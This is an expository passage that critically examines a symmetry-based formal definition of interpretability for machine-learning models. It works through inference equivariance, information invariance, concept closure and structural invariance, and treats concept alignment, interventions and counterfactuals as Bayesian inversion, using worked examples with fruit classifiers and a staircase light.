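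Researchers could use interventions to test how well a user understands causes. They could ask the user which concept value to change in order to turn "apple" into "not apple", make that change in the model, and check whether the output changes as the user expected.

Miller's survey shows why such answers are generally difficult to score. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. If someone asks why the model called an object an apple and not a melon, the answer is that it is small. If they ask why it did not call it a banana, the answer is that it is round. Both answers are correct, but each is wrong for the other question. People also select one or two causes from a possibly very long list, rather than expecting the complete cause, and certain biases affect their choice.

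A test therefore has to specify the comparison and which of the true causes count as a good answer, but the definition specifies neither. It also treats interpretability as a matter of degree without providing a scale, so it is unclear what would make "this model is interpretable" false.

### How far the charge holds

The claim that current definitions cannot be tested is too strong for simulatability. Besides the pilot by Kim and colleagues, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports experiments on whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's outputs, including those for altered inputs. The claim is more plausible for the definition based on causes, because testing it requires several further decisions. Barbiero and colleagues make a narrower claim, that earlier work lacks a *formal framework* for verifying interpretability.

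The experiments give no guarantee for inputs that nobody has tested. If a packer correctly predicts the model's answer for 21 randomly chosen photographs in a row, this rules out only an error rate above about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take 299 correct predictions in a row. Even that result would apply only to similar photographs, so a test on orchard pictures would give no assurance about pictures of supermarket shelves.

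Whether this is a serious defect depends on the purpose. Medicine and engineering routinely rely on statistical evidence. A 1% error rate may be good enough for sorting fruit, but it may not be if the errors are concentrated in rare, dangerous cases. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that formalising the definition does not solve the problem by itself. Their own formal version of predictability requires the user's answer to match the model's for every possible input, which is infeasible to check directly even for tiny black-and-white images. They need further conditions to make the check manageable.

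The complaint about design is closer to the truth, since a developer cannot work out which model to build from any of these informal definitions. It is less obvious that a definition should make this possible, since doctors can define a fever without knowing how to cure one. Barbiero and colleagues could reply that definitions based on symmetries have already guided design elsewhere in machine learning. For example, if a model's output must not depend on the order of its inputs, developers can have the model add up the inputs before doing anything else. Order then makes no difference for any set of inputs, including sets nobody has tested.

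Such a design rule would therefore also provide the missing guarantee, but only for a formal property of the model. Developers cannot guarantee through the model's design alone that a packer can predict its answers, because that also depends on the packer.

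## Defining interpretability by four symmetry conditions

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues give the fullest formal definition. They start from the informal idea that a user should be able to predict a model's answers, and formalize it as a condition called inference equivariance. They then point out three problems with this condition: there are far too many inputs to check, the translation between the model's variables and the user's words may be wrong, and a user who predicts the answers correctly may still not know how the model behaves.

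They add one condition for each problem. Information invariance reduces the number of cases, concept-closure invariance governs the translation, and structural invariance restricts the model to functions the user can reason about. A model is interpretable for a user if it satisfies all four conditions.

### Inference equivariance

A version of their example is a model that receives two numbers about a printed digit, X₁ and X₂, and outputs a third number, Y:

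| Printed digit | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the numbers learns nothing from this table. But suppose we translate X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and Y as "is even". There are two ways to get from the black 0 to an answer in words. We can run the model on (0, 0), get 1, and translate that as "even". Or we can translate (0, 0) as "not a one, not red" and let the user work out that the digit is even. The two routes agree for this digit and for the other two.

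Inference equivariance requires that, for every possible input, translating the model's output gives the same result as the user reasoning from the translated input. In symbols, τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for all x, where m is the model, τ is the translation and h is the user's own reasoning. Mathematicians draw these two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes when both lead to the same result.

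The words "every possible input" matter even in this small example, because the table has no row for a red 1. One user might think a digit is even unless it is a 1, while another might think a digit is even if it is red or is not a 1. They agree on all three rows but disagree about the red 1, so without a fourth row nobody can tell which of them is simulating the model.

The condition is also very easy to meet if there are no limits on the translation or the user. In the 2025 version of the theory, Barbiero and colleagues noted that any function is interpretable in principle, because the condition requires only that some translation and some h make the diagram commute. In an extreme case, the translation turns every output into "yes" and the user always answers "yes". The 2026 version requires h to come from a given set of "mental models", the kinds of function the user can reason with.

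The two versions also differ on partial success. Under the 2025 definition, a model was partially interpretable if the routes agreed for only some inputs, so interpretability was a matter of degree. The 2026 definition requires a model to satisfy every condition, although the constraints in the Standard Interpretable Model still allow for degrees by measuring how far a model departs from each condition.

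### Information invariance

A model that classifies black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all is infeasible, since it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion images per second. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly write in both papers that the number of inputs exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. An image would need 266 pixels to exceed that estimate.

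Their remedy is to have the model compress the image X into a smaller variable Z and compute the output Y from Z alone. Information invariance requires that I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X), so Z keeps all the information in the image that bears on the output. It also requires that the entropy H(Z) be much smaller than H(X), so Z discards most of the rest. Once we know Z, the image adds no information about the output, and the user only has to follow the step from Z to Y.

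If Z consists of ten yes-or-no values, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, which a computer can check in an instant. Checking one state covers every image that shares it, about 10²⁷ images on average.

A useful Z may not exist for a given task. Barbiero and colleagues rely on the manifold hypothesis, a common assumption in machine learning that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. The hypothesis is plausible for photographs that people take, but most of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images look like static, and it gives no reason to expect the model to compress those sensibly.

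Even when Z exists, it can have low entropy and still need a large table, although Barbiero and colleagues infer that low entropy makes the table small. Suppose a camera over a conveyor belt takes 10 by 10 images. The corner pixel is black when there is an object on the belt, which happens 1% of the time, and the other 99 pixels are random. Let Z be "empty" when the corner is white, and a copy of the other 99 pixels when it is black. If the model always gives the same answer for an empty belt, Z loses no relevant information. The image has about 99 bits of entropy and Z has about 1.07, but Z has 2⁹⁹ + 1 possible values, so its table is about half as long as the original.

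This is because entropy is an average, and rare cases barely affect it. A guarantee for every input has to cover the rare cases, which may be the dangerous ones. The 2025 paper limits the number of variables in Z instead of its entropy. This helps only if each variable also has few possible values. For example, ten scores from 0 to 100 have about 10²⁰ combinations.

Information invariance also does not restrict what Z means. If a model always gives the same answer to the same image, Z could be that answer, a single bit that keeps all the relevant information without explaining anything.

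### Concept-closure invariance

Barbiero and colleagues next require the model's variables to correspond to concepts the user has. They define a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects, where each set determines the other. A map β takes a set of words to every object that fits all of them, and a map γ takes a set of objects to every word that fits all of them. The pair is a concept if β takes the words to the objects and γ takes the objects back to the same words, a condition they call closure.

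Here is a small world of three objects and three words:

| Object | black | round | white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ball | yes | yes | no |
| Black 7 | yes | no | no |
| White plate | no | yes | yes |

The word "black" fits the ball and the 7. It is the only word that fits both, so we return to the word we started with, which makes "black" a concept. The word "white" fits only the plate, but "round" fits the plate too, so γ leads back to "white" and "round" together. In this world, "white" alone is not a concept, but it would become one if we added a white 7.

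A translation is sound if the new words apply to the same objects as the old ones. Translating "black" into the French "noir" is sound, because the ball and the 7 are both *noir*. Translating it into "un", which means "one", is not sound, because the 7 is not a one. The same test applies to a model's variables. If a concept encoder has an output labelled "round", it should switch on for exactly the objects that the user calls round. This rules out translating every output as "yes", since the user's word would then apply to objects that the model treats differently.

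Soundness depends on which objects are available for the test. If the black objects in the collection were exactly the round ones, translating "black" as "rond" (round) would pass. Similarly, an encoder tested only on orchard photographs could pass while confusing "ripe" with "surrounded by leaves". Barbiero and colleagues also recognise an identifiability problem: a model can swap the meanings of two concepts and still give the right answers.

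Many concepts are uncertain or vague, so the definition allows an encoder to output a probability that an object belongs to a concept, such as 0.9 for "red". This is more realistic, but a table with one row for each combination of probabilities would be infinitely long.

### Structural invariance

A user can know what every concept means and still be unable to follow what the model does with them. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a familiar example. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. With 1 for "up" and "on", there are four cases:

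| Switch A | Switch B | Light | A + B | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a user can reason only with linear models of the form w₁A + w₂B + b. The first row requires b = 0, and the next two rows require w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The user then predicts 2 for the last row, where the correct answer is 0.

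Letting the user say "on" whenever the total exceeds some cut-off t does not help. The second and third rows require w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above t, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be above 2t. The first and last rows require b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be at most t, so the same sum must be at most 2t. No weights and cut-off can satisfy both.

A second user can reason with piecewise-linear models, which follow different straight lines in different regions. This user can subtract B from A when A is at least as large as B, and A from B otherwise, which gives the right answer in all four rows. The light is therefore interpretable for the second user but not for the first.

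Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a student who understands only linear models and a researcher who also understands quadratic ones. They state the condition in category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the maps between them. The condition holds if some map from the class of interpretable models to the user's mental models preserves properties such as linearity. They therefore treat linearity, sparsity and monotonicity (the output never falls when a given input rises) as structural properties that suit some users and tasks, not as general principles of interpretability.

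It is unclear how much this adds to the first condition. In the 2026 version, inference equivariance requires h to be one of the user's mental models, so a user limited to linear models already fails to match the light. Barbiero and colleagues want the extra condition because correct predictions do not show that the user understands the model's internal behaviour. But they represent a model as a conditional probability distribution, which gives only the probability of each output for each input. A network with a million parameters that always outputs the difference between A and B has the same distribution as the one-line formula, so the condition does not distinguish them.

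They can distinguish them by describing a model as a combination of smaller steps. Their recipe for interpretable models allows steps that compute one concept from others, copy a concept, or discard one, and developers can connect these steps in sequence or side by side. Such a description also shortens the check. Nine steps with two yes-or-no inputs each can combine ten concepts into one answer, with a total of 36 rows to check instead of 1,024. But each intermediate result must itself be a concept the user knows, which may be hard to arrange.

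### What the verification theorem guarantees

Barbiero and colleagues bring the first three ideas together in Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper. Let D be the number of input features and K the number of concepts. According to the theorem, someone can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if three things hold:

- There are fewer concepts than features, so K < D, and the concepts keep all the information relevant to the task.
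- The remaining features add nothing to the prediction once we know the concepts.
- The translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

The proof is short. The output depends only on the concepts, so the user can ignore the features. The translation is sound, so the user can interpret each concept separately. There are at most 2ᴷ combinations of concept values, and 2ᴷ < exp(K) < exp(D).

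This count assumes yes-or-no concepts, though the theorem allows concepts with any whole-number values. The bound is also loose, since a model with 99 concepts for 100 pixels meets the condition K < D but still leaves 2⁹⁹ cases.

The proof of the "only if" part has a further problem, because it counts exp(K) steps for K variables where the first part counted 2ᴷ. If we count consistently, going through every black-and-white image of 100 pixels takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That is already below exp(100), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the argument does not show that compression is necessary. It is still true, and useful, that a task predictor with K yes-or-no concepts has at most 2ᴷ cases to check.

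The theorem also assumes that the translation is sound, which is a more serious limitation. To confirm that an encoder applies "round" correctly to every possible image, someone would have to examine all 2¹⁰⁰ of them, which is the problem the theorem was meant to avoid. The clearest example is a model with a single concept, "apple", and a task predictor that repeats it. The predictor's table has two rows, and almost any user could follow it. But the encoder is the whole original network, as opaque as before. A definition needs a rule that excludes such trivial models, and similar cases could be harder to spot.

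In their 2026 position paper, Barbiero and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models enforce concept closure "by construction". In the Standard Interpretable Model, however, they write that every concept-based model they compared, including the original bottleneck, encourages the right meanings only through a training penalty. They list how to build concept closure into the architecture efficiently and at scale as an open research question. The second account is more accurate, because the architecture can force the answer to depend on a neuron labelled "round" but cannot guarantee that the label is correct.

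Splitting the model into an encoder and a predictor still has some value. Suppose the encoder gets all ten concepts right in 299 random photographs, which is enough to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If someone has also checked all 1,024 rows of the predictor, a user who sees the concepts correctly will disagree with the model at most 1% of the time. But a tester could have reached the same figure without any theory, by comparing the user's answers with the model's on 299 photographs.

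The full table includes rare combinations that the sample would probably miss, such as one that occurs once in a million photographs. The table also remains valid when the photographs change, so a fruit company that moves the model from orchards to supermarkets has to test the encoder again, but not the predictor.

This advantage shrinks when the concepts leave out information that the task needs. The 2025 paper suggests recovering accuracy by letting the image determine the predictor's parameters. It acknowledges that users could not then know in advance how the predictor would behave on new images, so it also suggests restricting the predictor to a fixed "memory" of parameter settings. With five stored settings and ten yes-or-no concepts, a user would have 5,120 cases to check. The user could then know everything the predictor might do, but not which setting it would use for the next image.

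### The methods it rules out

Barbiero and colleagues use the conditions to exclude several popular approaches. They claim that these approaches do not meet the full definition, but the approaches could still be useful.

They argue that feature attribution fails information invariance because it explains an answer in terms of the original inputs and does not guarantee that a smaller sufficient variable exists. This complaint is reasonable for heat maps over thousands of pixels, but less convincing for a loan model with six inputs, which may not need compressing.

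The 2025 paper has a better argument for that case. An explanation produced after training requires two checks, one that the explanation matches the model and another that the user matches the explanation. A simple approximation of the loan model might be easy to follow but give a different answer from the model for some applicants.

Decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, fail concept closure when they work on pixels. A tree that tests whether pixel 4,812 is darker than some threshold has a simple form, but the user has no word for what it tests. A tree that uses age and blood pressure can pass, so the problem is the inputs rather than the trees. This fits Lipton's point that a familiar type of model may or may not have meaningful parts.

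Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance because the network can combine the features in any way, even if each feature has a clear meaning. The 2025 paper had mentioned them more favourably, as a way to search for a translation after training. The two views are compatible, since a tool can help users name a model's variables without making the rest of the computation easy to follow.

Concept-based models fail for the same reason if an unrestricted neural network computes the answer from the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the obvious replacement, a linear predictor, often classifies poorly. They also hold that some fields have their own requirements. For example, they consider monotonicity critical in medical risk scoring, so an unconstrained deep network would not be interpretable there, however accurate it was.

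These exclusions depend on the user, because structural invariance is relative to a user. A neural network that takes three yes-or-no concepts has only eight possible inputs, so someone who can remember a table of eight rows could simulate it perfectly, however complicated its internal arithmetic. Such a model fails the condition only for a user whose mental models do not include short tables.

### Replies to critics

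In the 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues respond to Murphy's view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition. They accept that the field has produced long lists of desired properties, but attribute this to a lack of formal foundations. They think these properties follow from a few principles. For example, they connect sparsity and completeness with information invariance, and faithfulness with concept closure. They add that every condition except information invariance refers to the user, so the definition can depend on the audience and the task and still be mathematical.

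The paper mostly does not derive these properties. It says that sparsity and the others "could be derived" and calls on other researchers to do the formal validation. At least one derivation looks doubtful. In the conveyor-belt example, Z has very low entropy and keeps all the relevant information, but it depends on all 100 pixels, so information invariance does not imply that a model uses few features.

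Another objection is that symmetries may not be enough to define interpretability. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means, for instance, so nobody can yet show that the four conditions capture it. Future work may also identify properties that need a different framework. Barbiero and colleagues reply that they designed the conditions to capture properties already in the literature, and that others can add or refine symmetries as new properties come up.

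This makes the framework flexible, but it also makes the general claim hard to refute. If researchers needed a fifth symmetry, the hypothesis that four suffice would be false, but the claim that interpretability must be defined by symmetries could still hold, however many were added. The Standard Interpretable Model already uses three symmetries instead of four, and Barbiero and colleagues say there that it is still unclear whether these characterise interpretability completely.

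They also consider the complaint that the mathematics will put off many interpretability researchers. They concede a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but reply that people can understand each condition through examples without learning category theory.

### Making the user part of the formula

The reply to Murphy depends on treating the user as a parameter. No shoe fits everyone, but we can define "fits" for everyone by comparing the length of the shoe with the length of the foot. Similarly, the four conditions could apply to every user and still produce different results for a student and a researcher with the same model.

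If Murphy's claim is only that interpretability varies with the audience, this is a good reply, and the two sides may agree on most of the substance. The 2025 paper described its definition as "not universal", which fits the verdicts, while the 2026 paper says its conditions preserve "mathematical universality", which fits the formula.

But the definition of "fits" is useful because we can measure feet, whereas Barbiero and colleagues take the structural properties of the user's mental models as given and provide no procedure for finding them. Researchers will then carry much of their disagreement into the choice of h. Those who think a sparse model is easier to understand will describe a user who can handle only a few concepts, others will describe a different user, and both descriptions will be consistent with the four conditions.

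*Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues, 2026) makes this freedom explicit in a related framework. It says that one model explains another for an observer if the observer perceives the first as similar to the second and less complex. Similarity is measured by the average gap, over all inputs, between two routes through a diagram, using the best translation the observer allows. If the observer allows no translation and counts answers only as the same or different, this gap is the proportion of inputs on which the models disagree.

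To measure a model's complexity, the observer assigns a number to each building block and adds up the numbers for the blocks in the model. Because Colombini and colleagues score a model's description and not only its outputs, they can give the million-parameter network and the one-line formula different scores. But they call the observer's choice of numbers "completely arbitrary", and a different choice can change which of two models scores as more complex.

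Two of the scoring rules they mention count a model's parameters and its nonlinear functions. A linear model that recognises apples from 10,000 pixels has 10,000 weights and no nonlinear functions. A network that takes ten concepts as input and has one layer of 20 neurons and a linear output has 241 parameters and 20 nonlinear functions. An observer who counts parameters will find the network far simpler, while one who counts nonlinear functions will prefer the linear model. Both can calculate their scores exactly, but the scores don't show which observer better represents a fruit packer.

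A developer could also build the model first and then define the user as someone who can follow it. To prevent this, the developer would have to specify h before testing the model and give evidence that the intended users reason as h describes. For a fruit packer, that evidence might include whether they can work out when the staircase light is on.

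## Alignment, intervention and counterfactuals as Bayesian inversion

The four conditions describe which models are interpretable, but not what people do with them. Barbiero and colleagues consider three uses. In alignment, developers fit the model's concepts to the user's. In an intervention, the user changes a concept's value and sees what follows. In a counterfactual, the user works out what the output would have been in a particular case if a concept had been different.

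They conclude that alignment, interventions and counterfactuals are all forms of Bayesian inversion. This is right for alignment, but the other two also require changing the model, and Bayes' theorem does not supply that change.

### Bayesian inversion

Bayesian inversion usually turns a rule that gives effects from causes into one that gives the probabilities of causes from observed effects. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, define it for any prior P(x) and conditional distribution P(y|x). First combine the two into a joint distribution, P(x,y) = P(y|x) × P(x). Then split the joint distribution the other way, into P(y) and P(x|y). The result is Bayes' theorem:

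P(x|y) = P(y|x) × P(x) / P(y),

where P(y) is the sum of P(y|x′) × P(x′) over every possible x′. Dividing by P(y) makes the new probabilities add up to 1, a step called normalisation.

One of their examples uses weather records for 14 days. People played on 9 of those days, 2 of which were sunny. Of the 5 days without play, 3 were sunny, so 5 days were sunny in all. The probability of play on a sunny day is therefore (2/9 × 9/14) / (5/14) = 2/5. Counting the sunny days gives the same answer, since people played on 2 of the 5.

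Inversion is more useful when the data contain no matching cases to count. None of the 14 days was sunny, cool, humid and windy. If the four weather features are independent of each other once we know whether people played, the formula still gives a probability of 0.205 that people play on such a day.

The formula does not require x to cause y. The weather affects whether people play, not the other way round, but the calculation still works starting from P(sunny|play). Inversion needs only the joint distribution, which is the same whichever variable is the cause. The direction of causation therefore doesn't matter for prediction, but it does matter when someone plans to change one of the variables.

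### Markov categories and string diagrams

Barbiero and colleagues draw their definitions as string diagrams, in which boxes represent conditional distributions and the wires connecting them carry the values of variables. A wire splits where the model copies a value and ends where the model discards one.

A Markov category is a collection of such boxes in which any diagram built from the boxes is itself a box in the collection. The boxes must also obey a few rules. For example, running a box and ignoring its output must be equivalent to ignoring its inputs. In *Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) credit the idea to Cho and Jacobs, Fritz, and Golubtsov.

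String diagrams resemble the graphs of Bayesian networks, which also connect variables to their causes, but *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2018) points out that string diagrams show copying and discarding explicitly. This prevents some mistakes. For example, the diagrams distinguish tossing a coin once and copying the result, which gives two results that always agree, from tossing it twice, which gives results that agree half the time. In ordinary notation every distribution is called P, and Di Lavore and colleagues blame this ambiguity for many of the apparent paradoxes of probability.

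An ordinary Markov category has no way to represent an observation, because the probabilities in every box must add up to 1. Di Lavore and colleagues explain the problem with a well-known puzzle. A governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden never names the prisoner who is asking, and chooses at random if both of the others will be executed. There are four possibilities:

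| Pardoned | Warden names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/6 |
| A | C | 1/6 |
| B | C | 1/3 |
| C | B | 1/3 |

The warden names B. This rules out the two middle rows and leaves probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2. Partial Markov categories allow totals below 1. A box drawn around the diagram stands for normalisation, which here means dividing by 1/2. Prisoner A's chance of a pardon is still 1/3, and prisoner C's has risen to 2/3.

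Barbiero and colleagues use the diagrams of partial Markov categories to keep a network's structure separate from the numbers it produces, which is important for interventions. The diagrams do not change the laws of probability.

### Alignment

Alignment fits the definition of Bayesian inversion without adjustment. A concept encoder has parameters Θ that determine what it detects. Developers start with a prior over Θ, observe the labels people give to some objects, and compute P(Θ|labels).

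Suppose there are only two candidate encoders for the concept "round". One responds to round objects and the other to objects surrounded by leaves. The developers consider the two encoders equally likely to match what people mean by "round". To allow for labelling mistakes, they assume that each label has a 0.9 probability of matching the right encoder's output. Someone then labels three photographs. All three labels match the first encoder's output, and one matches the leaf encoder's.

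| Encoder responds to | Prior | Probability of the labels | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round objects | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.3645 | 0.988 |
| Leaves | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.012 |

The last column, the posterior, is the probability of each encoder given the labels. It is each encoder's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.369.

Three labels were enough because they are 81 times as probable under the round encoder as under the leaf encoder. The prior still matters. Developers who had thought the leaf encoder 99 times as likely as the round one would give the round encoder a probability of only 0.45 after seeing the labels. With even prior odds, the posterior would have stayed at 0.5 if both encoders had agreed with every label.

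The figure of 0.988 is the probability that this encoder is the right one, assuming that one of the two is. It does not measure the encoder's accuracy. The calculation would give the same result even if people used "round" for something that neither encoder detects.

Allowing for slips also ensures that the update has a result. If the developers assumed that labels are never wrong, a single disagreement with a label would reduce an encoder's probability to 0. If each encoder disagreed with one label, normalisation would mean dividing by 0. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) therefore treats updating as an operation that sometimes has no result.

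Developers rarely compute a posterior over the parameters of a real encoder. When they train an encoder on its own, they usually search for the parameters that make the labels most probable. With equal priors, these parameters also have the highest posterior probability. In the example, training would return the round encoder and ignore the remaining 1.2% of the probability. Barbiero and colleagues say alignment inherits the theoretical guarantees of probabilistic inference, but guarantees about a full posterior do not automatically apply to a single best estimate.

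### Interventions as updates

Barbiero and colleagues define an intervention as an update to a concept's value. The prior is the concept's distribution given its usual inputs, such as a photograph. The user supplies new evidence, and the likelihood gives the probability of that evidence for each value of the concept.

This general definition can represent users who make mistakes. Suppose an encoder gives a probability of 0.3 that a fruit is red, and a packer who is right 90% of the time reports that it is red. The updated probability is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79, whereas setting it to 1 would assume that the packer is never wrong.

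Two familiar kinds of intervention are special cases. In a ground-truth intervention, the user replaces the model's value with the correct label for that object. In a do-intervention, named after Judea Pearl's notation do(C = k), the user sets the concept to a constant k regardless of the object. Barbiero and colleagues obtain both by discarding the concept's usual inputs, replacing its distribution with a uniform prior, and treating the new value as certain. The posterior then gives that value a probability of 1.

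In the 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues described both kinds more simply, as replacing a concept's distribution with the true one or with a constant, and did not present either as an inversion.

### Observing and setting

An example with a hidden common cause shows why the replacement matters. Suppose a model decides whether fruit is ready for sale. Its only concept, C, is 1 if the fruit is red, and its residual, U, is 1 if the skin looks ripe. The user can see C but not U.

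Half the photographs show ripe skin, so P(U=1) = 0.5. Ripe fruit is usually red, so the encoder outputs C = 1 with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0. The probability that the model outputs "ready" (Y = 1) is 0.2 + 0.2C + 0.5U. Ripeness therefore affects both the concept C and the output Y.

Here are the expected results for 1,000 photographs:

| Skin | Photographs | Encoder outputs C = 1 | "Ready" among those | "Ready" if the user sets C = 1 in all |
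|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 500 | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Unripe | 500 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 425 | 650 |

If the user selects the photographs that the encoder calls red, the output is "ready" for 425 of 500, or 85%. If the user instead sets C to 1 in every photograph, the output is "ready" for 650 of 1,000, or 65%. The second figure is lower because changing the model's value for "red" does not change how ripe the fruit looks.

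For C = 0, the corresponding figures are 25% and 45%. A user who only watched the model would see a difference of 60 percentage points between red and other fruit, but changing the concept makes a difference of only 20 points.

In a strict concept bottleneck model, observing all the concept values gives the same answer as setting the concepts to those values, because nothing else affects the output. The answers differ when the model has a residual. They can also differ when a user sets only one concept, since the others may be correlated with it.

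Observing C = 1 raises the probability of ripe skin from 0.5 to 0.9, by Bayes' theorem applied to the whole model. The probability of "ready" is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85.

To get the probability of "ready" when we set C to 1, we have to cut C from its causes before applying the theorem. The uniform prior does this by making C a coin toss independent of ripeness. Seeing C = 1 then leaves the probability of ripe skin at 0.5, so the probability of "ready" is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

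The cut changes the joint distribution, because C and U are correlated before the cut and independent afterwards. The cut is therefore not itself an inversion, since inversion factors the joint distribution differently but leaves it unchanged.

### Cutting the diagram

*Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) defines the cut as an operation on the diagram, not on the probabilities. The cut replaces the box that produces a variable with a uniform distribution and discards the wires that led into the box.

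Their example is a dispute between a scientist and a tobacco company. Both sides agree on how often smokers and non-smokers get cancer. The scientist's diagram has a single wire from smoking to cancer, so making people smoke would give them cancer at the rate seen among smokers. The company's diagram adds a hidden cause, such as genes, that affects both smoking and cancer. In that case, making people smoke might have no effect on their cancer rate. Both diagrams fit the same data, so nobody can calculate the effect of the cut from the data alone.

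A clinical trial could test whether smoking causes cancer by assigning people to smoke at random, but it would be unethical. The scientist can sometimes answer the question without a trial by measuring a third variable. Suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the hidden cause does not affect tar directly. In the invented data that Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi use, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer, and 59% of smokers have tar. After adjusting for the proportion of smokers in the population, they calculate that 76% of people would get cancer if everyone had tar, and 23% if nobody did.

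If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would therefore be 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23 = 54%. The same calculation gives 25% if nobody smoked. Smoking causes cancer in this example, but the hidden cause made its effect look larger than it is. The calculation uses only conditional probabilities, but which ones to combine depends on the assumptions in the diagram.

Barbiero and colleagues could reply that their definition inverts only the concept's own box, separately for each value of its inputs. In the fruit model, this gives the right answer even without a uniform prior. The probability of C = 1 is 0.9 for ripe skin and 0.1 for unripe skin, and normalising divides each of these by itself. The result is 1 in both cases, so C = 1 provides no evidence about the skin, and the probability of "ready" is 0.65.

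This reply is mathematically correct, but it still makes a cut, now by choosing where to draw the normalisation box. A box around the encoder alone gives 0.65, and one around the whole model gives 0.85. Bayes' theorem does not determine which to use. Inverting the encoder alone also fails if the encoder never outputs 1 for unripe skin, because normalising would then divide 0 by 0. The uniform prior avoids this problem.

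Ground-truth and do-interventions can also have different effects across many objects, although their formulas look alike. If the encoder's values in the table were all correct, replacing them with the true labels would change nothing, and the output would still be "ready" for 85% of the red fruit. Only a do-intervention, which sets the same constant for every object, breaks the link between redness and ripeness, so the 2025 paper recommends it over a ground-truth intervention for estimating a concept's causal effect.

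A packer who knows only that the encoder calls a fruit red is right to expect the output "ready" with the higher probability, 0.85, because the redness is evidence of ripeness. To predict what overwriting the value would do on a typical photograph, the packer needs 0.65.

### Counterfactuals

Counterfactuals concern a particular case whose outcome we already know. Barbiero and colleagues follow the standard three-step approach from causality research: abduction, action and prediction.

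For example, a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Let C be the lower switch, U the upper switch and Y the light, so Y = C XOR U. The upper switch is up 10% of the time, regardless of the lower switch's position. Someone downstairs sees that the lower switch is up and the light is off, but cannot see the upper switch. Would the light have been on if the lower switch had been down?

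Abduction means working out the hidden variables from what happened. With the lower switch up, the light is off only if the upper switch is up too, so U must be 1. Action means copying the model with the same hidden variables and setting C to 0 in the copy. Prediction means running the copy, which gives 0 XOR 1 = 1, so the light would certainly have been on.

Without the observation, the upper switch would be up with probability 0.1, so if the lower switch were put down, the light would be on with probability only 0.1.

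Only abduction is a Bayesian inversion in the ordinary sense. Action cuts a variable off from its causes, and prediction runs the model forwards. Barbiero and colleagues describe abduction as observing Y, but it may need more evidence than that. If the lower switch is up half the time, seeing only that the light is off leaves the probability that the upper switch is up at 0.1, so the person also has to see the lower switch.

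Jacobs, Széles and Stein, whose approach Barbiero and colleagues follow, draw the actual and imagined cases side by side and connect both to the same hidden variables. In one of their examples, a medical treatment reduces the overall probability of survival from 40% to 25%. For an untreated patient who died, the probability of surviving with treatment would have been 1/46, or about 2%. For an untreated patient who survived, it would have been 49/454, or about 11%. The overall probabilities do not show either figure.

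Counterfactuals also depend on more than the probability of each output for each input. In the staircase example, the light is on 90% of the time when the lower switch is up and 10% of the time when it is down. A single faulty switch would give the same probabilities if it failed to turn the light on 10% of the time when up and failed to turn it off 10% of the time when down. If the two faults are independent, seeing the light off with the switch up provides no information about the other fault. The probability that the light would have been on with the switch down is therefore 0.1, instead of 1 as with two switches.

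Both versions have the same conditional probability table, and Barbiero and colleagues represent a model by that table. They require the user to rewrite the model so that all randomness comes from hidden source variables, but this example has at least two such rewritings, which give different answers. Causal definitions of interpretability address this by making the mechanism part of the model.

The problem is less serious for most trained networks, because developers have the mechanism. A network with no built-in randomness always gives the same output for the same photograph and concept values. If developers have the photograph, they can keep it fixed, change a concept and run the rest of the network again. They do not need Bayes' theorem, because there are no hidden variables to infer.

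### One algorithm in principle

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the unification would "in principle" let a single algorithm carry out all three tasks, and give the example of belief propagation, in which neighbouring parts of a network repeatedly exchange probabilities. Developers could use the same software to align a model, correct its concepts and ask what would have happened if something had been different, as long as the software also had a command for cutting.

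Jacobs, Széles and Stein also note that inverting a diagram yields a rule for every possible observation at once. A hospital could therefore compute the rules for common tests in advance, instead of repeating the calculation for each patient.

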